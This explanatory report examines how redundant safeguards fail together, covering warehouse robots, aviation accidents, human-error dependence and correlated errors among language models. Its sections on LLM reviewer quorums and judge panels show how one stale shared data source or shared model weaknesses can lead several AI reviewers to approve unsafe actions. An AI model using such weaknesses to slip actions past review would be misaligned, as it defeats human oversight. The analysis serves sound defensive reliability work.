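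- Particular risk analysis takes one event, such as a fire or a bird strike, and traces everything it could damage. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software for including such events in a fault tree. Its example is an engine burst, whose debris can disable several components simultaneously. The analyst can also specify that the faults follow one another.
- Common mode analysis checks the places where a fault tree joins two faults with an AND. The analyst looks for anything that could make them occur together, such as the same part number, software or maintenance crew.

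A zonal analysis of the warehouse might find that the cables of all the ceiling cameras run through the same tray as the reservation service's power cable. The cameras and the reservation service would appear unrelated on a diagram of the software.

The equivalent search for road vehicles is called dependent failure analysis and covers both common causes and cascades. Its requirements are in part 9 of the functional safety standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). Deciding how much remaining dependence is acceptable is harder than finding it, because there is no simple numerical threshold.

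Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, is a working checklist for this analysis. Its five categories could be applied to the warehouse as follows:

| Category | Where to look in the warehouse | What could go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | The drive program and stop-sensor program read braking distances from one file | A wrong entry makes the robot drive too fast and the sensor react too late | A fixed minimum distance stored in the sensor |
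| Communication | All robots receive the list of closed aisles by radio | Nine get the new list and three keep the old one | Robots confirm the list's version number |
| Shared information inputs | The drive and the modified stop sensor both use the ceiling-camera position | The robot goes to the wrong place and ignores what it meets there | A sensor that stops for any close object, whatever the map shows |
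| Unintended impact | Radio messages and stop sensor use the same processor | A flood of messages delays the stop command | Reserved processor time for the sensor |
| Development | One engineer wrote the crossing rules and the tests for them | The tests repeat the engineer's misunderstanding | Tests by someone who works from the requirements alone |

The checklist counts a software library as a shared resource only if a function and its safety mechanism both use it. This sensibly limits the work on one vehicle. In a fleet, the analyst should also include libraries that different robots share, because the other robots may be part of the protection. The checklist rates every entry "medium" in importance, so it doesn't help the analyst decide where to begin. It also has no category for dust, water or power cuts, and the aviation methods are better suited to these.

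Dependence can exist without any shared component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that a collision with a truck may affect a car's occupants differently from one with another car. The car's ability to track other vehicles and the injury in a collision are then statistically dependent. In an invented example, half the vehicles ahead are trucks, and the car fails to track 1% of cars and 3% of trucks. The resulting collisions cause severe injury 10% of the time with cars and 50% of the time with trucks. Multiplying the average failure rate of 2% by the average injury rate of 30% gives a 0.6% chance of severe injury. The correct figure is 0.8%, because the car fails to track trucks more often and collisions with them are more harmful.

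### Five reviewers and one stale source

Operators of LLM agents sometimes require several agents to approve a risky action, such as deleting a copy of a database. This resembles redundancy in hardware, but the reviewers may all rely on the same telemetry store. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) defines an "epistemic fault domain" as the set of reviewers that one upstream fault can reach. It measures the protection the votes provide by the "structural epistemic cut", the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to carry a decision.

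Suppose there are five reviewers and three must approve. Three of them read the same telemetry store, which has stopped updating and reports that nobody is using the database. The other two have their own sources. The stale store alone can mislead three reviewers, which is enough for approval, so the cut is 1. If all five had separate sources, misleading three of them would take three faults, so the cut would be 3.

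He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of approvals needed stays the same. If three approvals are needed, any set of faults that reaches three of five reviewers still reaches the same three after two more join. The smallest set of faults that reaches three reviewers therefore can't become larger. The proof assumes that the new reviewers don't change what the original ones read.

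The cut can become smaller, though. Suppose the five reviewers have separate sources, so the cut is 3, and the two newcomers read the first reviewer's source. A fault in that source now reaches three reviewers, and the cut falls to 1.

The operator can raise the cut by giving reviewers separate sources or by requiring more votes. In the original example, requiring four approvals would raise it to 2, since the stale store alone would no longer be enough. But any two reviewers could then block a necessary change, whereas before it took three.

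The cut depends on which faults the analyst has listed. If two reviewers must both approve and they use different programs to look up the data, the cut appears to be 2. But if both programs query the same database, and the analyst lists that database as a possible fault, the cut is 1. Listing another shared source can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged.

Even when the cut is 1, the single fault may not succeed, because a reviewer may notice that the data is old. A cut of 3 guarantees that one or two listed faults can't cause the approval of an unsafe action, but only if the analyst has included every dependency and every wrong approval comes from a listed fault. The second condition may not hold, because an agent may simply reason badly.

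He and Yu support the theory with simulations. Each row here covers 450 unsafe actions, with one fault activated each time:

| Reviewers | Approvals needed | Reviewers the fault reaches | Cut | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2% |

When reviewers shared a source, adding more of them made the result slightly worse. A single reviewer occasionally avoided the error, but in a larger group the misled majority outvoted the few who avoided it.

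Another simulation compared the effect of giving reviewers separate sources with the effect of giving them different models. Each action needed approval from two of three reviewers. When the reviewers shared a faulty source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if they all used one model and 96.8% if they used three. With separate sources, they approved 6.7% in both cases.

These simulations used no language models. The reviewers were random draws with programmed failure probabilities, so the small effect of changing models follows from how He and Yu set up the simulation. They also left faults common to one model family out of this comparison. How often real models make the same mistake still has to be measured. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing deployed agents but report no results from them, so only proofs and simulation currently support the cut.

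### What the defences cost

Separate evidence paths are the most direct defence against a shared input. The warehouse robots could check the ceiling cameras against floor markers. If the two disagree, a robot can't tell which is wrong, so it needs a third source or has to stop. The operator has to keep the markers clean and make sure that nobody used the ceiling cameras to position them. Separate sources also produce more disagreements, which are useful as warnings, but someone has to investigate them. In He and Yu's simulation, the rate of disagreement between reviewers rose from 25.8% to 90.8% when a source was faulty.

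Diverse design means using different methods or products for the same job. Hauge and colleagues consider it valuable for measuring liquid levels when density and composition vary, but less valuable for valves and pressure transmitters. With more types of device on site, technicians get less practice with each one and may make more mistakes. Diverse software can still fail on the same inputs. In classic experiments cited by He and Yu, separately written programs often did so, because they shared a specification or because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

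An independent local fallback lets each agent reach a safe state without the channel. The robots' stop sensors are such a fallback as long as they don't use the shared positions. A fallback that is rarely needed can be broken for months before anyone notices. For certain hidden failures in aircraft, the FAA suggests that the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure can persist should not exceed 1/1,000. If a stop sensor failed on average once in 10,000 hours, the same rule would require a check every ten hours. This is easy if the robot can test its own sensor each time it charges, but having a technician do it would be expensive.

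Staged updates limit how many agents a bad update can reach. The operator might install new software on one robot, wait a day, then update three more and finally the rest. Until the last robot is updated, the fleet runs two versions, which is dangerous if they number the crossings differently. Staging also delays urgent security fixes for most of the robots. And a day's trial won't reveal a fault that appears only during a fire alarm, so all twelve robots could still receive it.

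Agents are less tightly coupled when their reactions to a shared event are spread over time. If the reservation service restarts and twelve robots immediately request slots, the requests may overload it again. If each robot waits for a random time of up to 30 seconds, the service receives one request every 2.5 seconds on average, but the average robot is delayed by 15 seconds. Random delays don't work for emergencies, because a robot with a person in front of it has to brake at once, even if eleven others are braking too.

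### When "stop when unsure" is the shared failure

A fallback that every agent shares is itself a coupling factor. One example is Waymo's rule that its vehicles wait for confirmation at some dark traffic lights.

The warehouse robots also stop when they lose their position data. Suppose each spends a tenth of its time on the escape route. When one robot's receiver breaks, there is a 10% chance that it stops on the route, and the supervisor has only one robot to move. When the camera service breaks, all twelve stop. If their locations are independent, the chance that at least one is on the escape route is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

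A fire can burn through the cameras' cable tray and also set off the alarm, causing a camera outage and an evacuation at the same time. Suppose the building has one evacuation a year and the cameras are down for one hour a year. If the two are unrelated, an evacuation will begin during an outage about once in 8,760 years. If one evacuation in twenty begins with such a fire, the robots will be standing still during an evacuation once in twenty years.

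The robots could instead use their wheel sensors to drive to a clear bay. That works for one robot, but if all twelve choose the nearest bay and it has room for three, nine will queue outside. The operator could assign each robot its own bay in advance. The operator could also forbid robots from entering the escape route unless they can cross it without further instructions. This rule would slow normal work, since robots would often have to wait for a free path.

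Software agents can get stuck in a similar way. He and Yu propose a controller that blocks an approved change if the cut is too low, and that treats unknown dependencies as shared. This is a reasonable precaution for a single doubtful change. But if the log that records the reviewers' sources stopped working, every dependency would become unknown and the controller would block all changes, including any repair to the log. The operator would need another way to authorise that repair, with its own protection against misuse.

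## How often do AI agents fail on the same cases?

The beta factor and the epistemic cut are useful only if someone knows which failures coincide in practice. Software engineers argued about this long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1980s, some designers of critical systems used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs then vote. The designers calculated the benefit by multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later proposed STAMP, published a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all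 27 on a million more.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 130 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Algirdas Avižienis, his group in Los Angeles and other advocates of N-version programming disputed the result. They objected that the students had worked without the discipline of an industrial project, which would have produced better and more varied programs. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. They had shown that calculations of the benefit of voting should not assume that programs fail independently, but they had not shown that voting is useless.

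*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts the usual explanation for shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in ten is hard and makes any program fail half the time, while the rest cause no failures. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs with no code in common fail together on 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that the problem is worse for AI agents from the start, because they often share a model and tools by design.

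### Inherited errors and common weaknesses

An agent that continues another agent's work can fail because it received bad work or because it has the same weakness as its partner. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) separated these two causes using about 30,000 tasks. They fixed their main hypotheses in advance and scored the results with a program rather than a language model.

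In the main arrangement, one agent handed its output to a second. When both ran on the same small Mistral model, they both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. The researchers measured the association with an odds ratio. The odds of failing are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded, and it is 1 if the failures are independent. For 6,000 tasks with models from different vendors, the published rates correspond to these counts:

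| | Second agent fails | Second agent succeeds | Odds of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 1,987 | 289 | 6.9 to 1 |
| First agent succeeds | 225 | 3,499 | 1 to 15.6 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 107. The probability of failure rises from 6% to 87%, so failure becomes about 14 times as likely, not 107 times. With the same model in both positions, the odds ratio was about 784.

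Some of this association probably arises because the second agent inherits failures from the first. When the researchers put a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, in first position, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37% to 6%, although its own model had not changed.

In another arrangement, three workers ran in parallel and two had to succeed. Parallel workers can't inherit errors from each other, yet pairs on the same model still had odds ratios between about 140 and 205, so inheritance cannot fully explain their shared failures.

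Parallel workers would also fail together if a task were hard for all of them. The researchers therefore replaced one agent's model, and the odds ratio fell by a factor of six to eight, which would leave an odds ratio of roughly 20 for parallel workers. The association between two workers whose model stayed the same throughout did not change significantly. Using the same model therefore causes some of the joint failures, and task difficulty may account for much of the rest.

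When the two agents used different models, choosing different vendors as well made no reliable difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. The gap was not significant when measured by the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to differences in failure rate than simple overlap is. The overlap between the two agents' failures was 74% for the pair from one vendor and 79% for different vendors, but this made the pair from one vendor look more independent than it was. The second Mistral model failed on 51% of its tasks, often when the other agent did not, which lowered the overlap.

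### Two opinions from nine judges

Most other studies report the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two agents' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the share of faults missed by both is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

From ρ, an analyst can calculate how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Take *n* reviewers who each err with probability *p*. The share of them that errs on a case has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. For *m* independent reviewers it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

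m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98. The limit is 1/ρ, so adding reviewers can never raise the equivalent number above two. The formula describes how much the panel's error rate fluctuates, not how often a majority vote will be right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have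 been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one pair in eleven.

The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings.

Ghanem and Al-Bander used this panel to estimate a beta factor for AI reviewers. They treat the reviewers like redundant components, so a shared cause makes all of them miss a fault, and their other misses are independent. If each reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*, the beta factor is:

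β = ρ / (1 − p(1 − ρ))

They rounded the panel's effective size to two independent opinions, which implies a ρ of 0.4375. With an assumed miss rate of 10%, this gives a β of 0.46, which they compare with the 0.005 to 0.05 expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics.

Kohli's judges erred on about 32% of the pairs, far more than the assumed 10%. Putting the measured values into the formula gives a β of 0.49, so the assumed miss rate hardly affects the result. But the model fits the panel badly. A β of 0.49 implies that all nine judges err together on at least 158 of the 1,000 pairs, but Kohli counted 51. Only about 16% of an average judge's errors fell on those 51 pairs.

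Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge their estimate is an upper limit. In their model, all nine reviewers would miss the same fault in 4.6% of cases. With the same miss rate and correlation, this would be only 0.9% in an alternative model where faults vary smoothly in difficulty. They also warn that results from judging text may not carry over to audits. An analyst could reasonably use 0.46 as a pessimistic value, but it's not a measured property of AI agents.

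### Do better models make more varied errors?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models were right only 63% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

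Adding more independent judges to a panel helps only if they are accurate enough. The errors of strong and weak judges were almost uncorrelated (0.07), so adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its equivalent number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, where the strong judges did much worse, the mixed panel was ahead by 71.3% to 68.0%.

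*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models, 349 in its largest dataset, and also reports that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), seven models made trading decisions in 64 invented market scenarios. More capable pairs behaved more alike, even after the researchers removed the part of their behaviour that corrected wrong prices. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but the study had only 21 pairs of models and could easily have missed an effect.

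Studies disagree about how much the vendor matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 within families of models and 0.46 between them on a mix of easier benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference between strong judges from one provider and strong judges from several. The fact that models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent, and an operator should measure their independence.

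Some very high correlations come partly from the way researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for three models' forecasts of 568 events, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters always say about 50%, with a little unrelated noise, both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and too high by the same amount when it doesn't. Their errors correlate almost perfectly because they share the outcome, even though neither has a misconception. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 for 15 models' average errors per question on rough numerical estimates. A few questions with enormous answers inflated this, and more robust calculations gave about 0.65.

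| Study | Task | Models | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 3 strong models | 0.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 5 small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 models | 0.39 |
| Chen | Mixed benchmarks; a harder one | 15 models | 0.46; 0.38 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | 3 models | 0.77, raised by the shared outcome |
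| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 15 small models | 0.83; about 0.65 by robust methods |

None of these tasks resembles driving or repairing servers, so the values are at best a starting point for such agents.

### When every model is wrong

The most important measure for agents that are supposed to back each other up is how often they all fail together, which an average over pairs does not show. Chen counted such cases among 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the strongest of mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so any system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, would have failed on those 17.

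All the AI models failed on 17 problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about seven. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could lie anywhere between 3% and 8%. The underestimate is still worrying for a safety analysis, because a low average correlation can hide a group of cases on which every model fails. The models all failed on 7.9% of programming tasks.

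Some apparent shared failures can come from errors in the test itself. A wrong answer key marks every model wrong on the same question, which looks like a shared failure. Chen's first grading program misread long answers and underrated one model by 26 percentage points, so Chen had to regrade everything. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the results little.

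Even when at least one model is right, the system still has to identify which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so a vote can make a shared error look like a confident answer.

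Another approach is to predict which model will be right and ask only that one. On Chen's mixed benchmarks, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of choosing a model for each question, and none reliably improved on always using the best overall model.

### Three models read chemical hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy on a safety-related task. Three models read saved images of European Chemicals Agency web pages and extracted each substance's official hazard statements, such as a code for "highly flammable". A voting program kept each statement that at least two models reported. The study used nine substances, and each model read each page ten times.

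No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven separated the models clearly. To estimate failure probabilities, the researchers assumed that 80% of real requests would involve substances with several statements:

| Arrangement | Failed runs, several statements | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
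| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. An operator who knew which model was best could have used it alone, but voting is more attractive to an operator who doesn't know, or who expects the ranking to change with the next update.

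The calculation follows the same logic as HiP-HOPS and treats the voting program as another part that can fail. Assuming the program fails on 5% of requests, the system would fail on 8.3% to 10.8% and lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. In the experiment, the vote failed once, when a server error left only two answers. The program then required both remaining models to agree, but one had omitted a statement. Testing the vote with all three models available would not have revealed this weakness in its fallback.

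The sample of only seven substances is a serious limitation. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's came from three others, so the two never failed on the same substance. If Gemini's one and Qwen's three had been picked at random from the seven, there would still have been a 57% chance of no overlap. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the estimates were too uncertain to show a difference between the vote and the best model.

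### Does voting tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They aim for 3.4 errors per million actions, a target from manufacturing, using cheap models that each err 5% of the time. If errors were independent, 13 voters would reach the target, because a majority of seven or more would err together only about once in a million actions. They then state that 11 voters can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

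That contradicts the paper's own bound for correlated voters:

system error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error of independent voters) + ρ × p

The second term represents cases in which all the voters err together. With *p* at 5%, a correlation of 0.99 would make this term about 50,000 errors per million. With 13 voters, the bound stays within the target only if the correlation is at most about 0.00005. Eleven voters miss the target even with no correlation, because independent errors produce 5.8 failures per million. The same paper says elsewhere that 13 voters are necessary.

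The mistake seems to be an algebra slip. The printed formula for the maximum correlation actually gives the minimum of 1 − ρ, so it produces a value close to 1 where the correct answer is close to 0.

Patel and colleagues report a measured correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. In their own statistical model, this correlation gives about 4,000 errors per million with 13 voters, over a thousand times the target. A model in which task difficulty varies smoothly still gives roughly 2,000. Yet they report reaching 3.4 per million in three business applications. An observed rate that low would need strong evidence, since even a million graded actions would contain only three or four errors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

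Voting may still be worthwhile at a correlation of 0.08, because it reduces errors from 50,000 to 4,000 per million. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the paper claims.

Adding layers of votes can reduce accuracy if messages between the layers get garbled. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses agents that vote in groups and pass each result up to a higher group. Suppose each group has three members who are each slightly better than chance, and one message in ten arrives with the opposite answer. In this model, if errors are independent, each layer multiplies the advantage over chance by 1.2. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the factor is 1.0 and extra layers make no difference. Above 0.5, the advantage shrinks at every layer, and after enough layers the result is no better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues tested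 the theory only in simulations.

### Different models, same evidence

A second model, if it is good enough, can catch errors caused by the first model's particular weaknesses. An operator should compare the models' combined vote with the best single model, because a comparison with the average model makes voting look better than it is.

Using different models does not protect against wrong evidence. The judges in these panels all read the same questions, so the measured correlations describe how models behave when given identical and mostly sound evidence. If the chemical pipeline had saved the page for the wrong substance, all three models could have read it perfectly and voted unanimously for the wrong hazards. The experiment did not test this case because it used correct, saved pages, but Tunctürk and colleagues warn that copies of the last agent cannot mask an error from an earlier stage.

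Replacing the models with a conventional program doesn't necessarily help either. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a simple checking program shares no training data with an AI agent, but if both read the records through the same connection, the program inherits that connection's faults. They cite a system that cut off web pages at about eight megabytes. A digital signature on a shortened page is valid, so a checker that relies on the signature would not detect the missing part.

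## How do these systems differ from ones run by people?

Pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers also depend on shared channels. Investigators have reconstructed two of the worst failures almost second by second, and someone who analyses robots would recognise much of what went wrong.

### Tenerife: two radio calls at once

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, and 583 people died. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway, and cloud hid them from the control tower. The crews and the tower relied on the radio to know where each plane was.

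A KLM aircraft was waiting to take off while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway ahead. The KLM copilot read back the tower's route instructions, which did not include permission to take off, and added that they were "now at takeoff". The controller thought he meant that the aircraft was in position, and told it to stand by. The Pan Am crew had heard the same phrase and, to make their own position clear, reported at the same moment that they were still taxiing down the runway. The overlapping calls produced a three-to-four-second whistle in the cockpit of the KLM aircraft, which was already rolling.

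The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, quotes the Spanish investigators' finding that the overlap left the tower's warning less clear than it should have been but still intelligible. The official report by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), lists the overlap only as a possible contributing factor. It gives the KLM captain's conduct as the fundamental cause, beginning with his decision to take off without clearance.

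Seconds later, the KLM crew could hear the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear of the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway, and the captain replied emphatically that it was clear. Neither the engineer nor the copilot objected again, perhaps because of the captain's great prestige. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

The tower's order and the Pan Am report used the same frequency, and they overlapped because both speakers reacted sensibly to the same odd phrase. They were therefore not separate safeguards, though an analyst might have counted them that way.

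### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. The aircraft had been flying at the same height on crossing paths, under a controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which detects nearby aircraft and can tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, gives these times:

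| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A warning system alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries in vain to phone Zurich |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
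| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority for avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The BFU lists the incomplete and partly contradictory rules for TCAS among the causes of the accident.

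Several safeguards on the ground were missing at the same time. Technical work that night had removed the visual collision warning from the controller's screen, with no indication there that it was gone. The same work had taken the main telephone lines out of use, and the backup telephone had a defect. The controller was working alone at two desks, each with its own radio frequency, while his colleague rested. Part of the Boeing's report coincided with a call from a third aircraft on the other frequency, so he had to listen to both at once.

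### How alike are the operators?

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors. One of its most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from a handbook for nuclear power plants. According to a 1980 draft of the handbook, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complete independence between two people working on the same job is very unusual.

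Suppose one operator sets a valve and another checks it, and *k* is the checker's basic error probability, meaning the probability of an error if nothing else influences the task. THERP gives five formulas for the probability that the checker errs once the first operator has erred. If both operators have a basic error probability of 0.01, the results are:

| Dependence | Formula | Checker errs after the first error | Both err |
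|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The low, moderate and high levels are about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from *k* to certainty. Even low dependence makes a double error six times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent.

Analysts judge the level of dependence, and when in doubt they choose the higher level. Dependence rises if two tasks are close together in time or place, or if the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. The handbook gives the example of someone checking their own tax return. Adding up a column of figures the same way again means high dependence, while adding from the bottom up means low dependence. After a day, the arithmetic is practically independent, but someone who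 misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again.

The NRC draft calls the numbers interim values, but they have been in use for over four decades. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) found no documented technical basis for them. They have begun to estimate dependence from experiments in which students operated a simplified reactor simulator. Their eight published examples put dependence at 20% to 100% of the way to certainty, all above THERP's moderate level. But each example includes only one or two trials in which a student failed both actions, and the examples omit pairs of actions that never failed together. Both actions are also by the same person, so the results are weak evidence about one person checking another.

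The error correlation ρ can be placed on THERP's dependence scale. If two operators have the same basic error probability k, then by the definition of ρ, the second errs after the first with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)k. This is THERP's formula, with ρ as the fraction of the way from k to certainty. Kohli's nine language models, with an average correlation of 0.39, would fall between moderate and high dependence. The three strong models tested by Hossain and colleagues, at 0.56, would be slightly above high.

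Identical copies of a program that involves no randomness have a β of 1 for programming errors, meaning complete dependence. LLM agents usually choose their words partly at random, so copies may differ somewhat, but an analyst should assume complete dependence unless there is evidence for less.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, was designed for people, and one of its simplifications fits copies of the same agent badly. Its handbook has no level between high and complete dependence, because for two people the choice changes the result by a factor of two at most. Suppose instead that there are twelve agents, each with a 0.01 probability of erring on its own. Under high dependence, each agent after the first errs with probability 0.505 if the previous ones did, so the probability that all twelve err is 0.01 × 0.505¹¹, or about 5 in a million. Under complete dependence it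 is 0.01, about 1,800 times as high.

The handbook also assumes that each task depends only on the one immediately before it, which may suit one operator working through a procedure. If twelve robots read the same faulty map, their errors come from the map rather than from the robot that acted before them. Distance in time and place makes people more independent, but it doesn't make a copy of the same system more independent if it reads that map in another city a week later.

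A newer method from the NRC may be easier to adapt. The analyst works out how one human failure changes the context of the next task, then uses that new context to calculate the probability of error in that task. An analyst of agents could name the shared cause instead of choosing a level of dependence.

Similarity can also prevent accidents. At Überlingen, the two aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. A fleet that applies the same priority rule everywhere avoids such conflicts, so the analyst has to examine both what happens when every agent makes the same mistake and what happens when two agents follow different rules.

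### How much do reaction times vary?

In the Boeing at Überlingen, the captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the TCAS instruction to descend, but the crew took 23 seconds to tell the controller. The copilot had been in the lavatory, and the radio frequency had only just become free when he got back and put on his headset. Human reaction times depend on chance circumstances like these, so an analyst needs a range of times that includes some very long delays.

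Reaction times vary much less among robots with the same software and hardware than among people, which makes it easier to set a safe distance between the robots. But variation sometimes helps. When two people meet in a doorway and both stop, one usually moves a little earlier and the other lets them through. Two robots that each wait exactly three seconds would start together and stop again, so they need random delays, like those that spread out slot requests after a restart.

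LLM agents' response times are less predictable because harder requests may take longer. If all the agents use the same model service, a slowdown in that service delays all of them. The analyst should therefore treat the service as another shared channel and not rely on its average delay.

### Can the operators repair a message or leave the channel?

People often notice when a message makes no sense and ask again. Before the collision at Tenerife, the tower told the Pan Am crew to leave the runway at the third exit. The captain thought he had heard "first", so the crew asked for confirmation and stressed the word "third". The controller counted aloud to three, which settled the number, but the crew still wondered which exits the controller was counting and did not ask again. They passed the exit the tower probably meant. The Spanish investigators did not consider the missed exit very relevant,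 because the crew never claimed to have left the runway.

People can also switch to another channel when one isn't working. During the San Francisco power cut, while emergency dispatchers were having trouble with Waymo's telephone line, the mayor heard that the company's cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, and that the company complied. That call probably wasn't listed as a backup channel in any emergency plan.

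Such repairs take time and attention. The Zurich controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed arrival, which distracted him while the other two aircraft converged. The Karlsruhe controller had the right information more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get it to Zurich.

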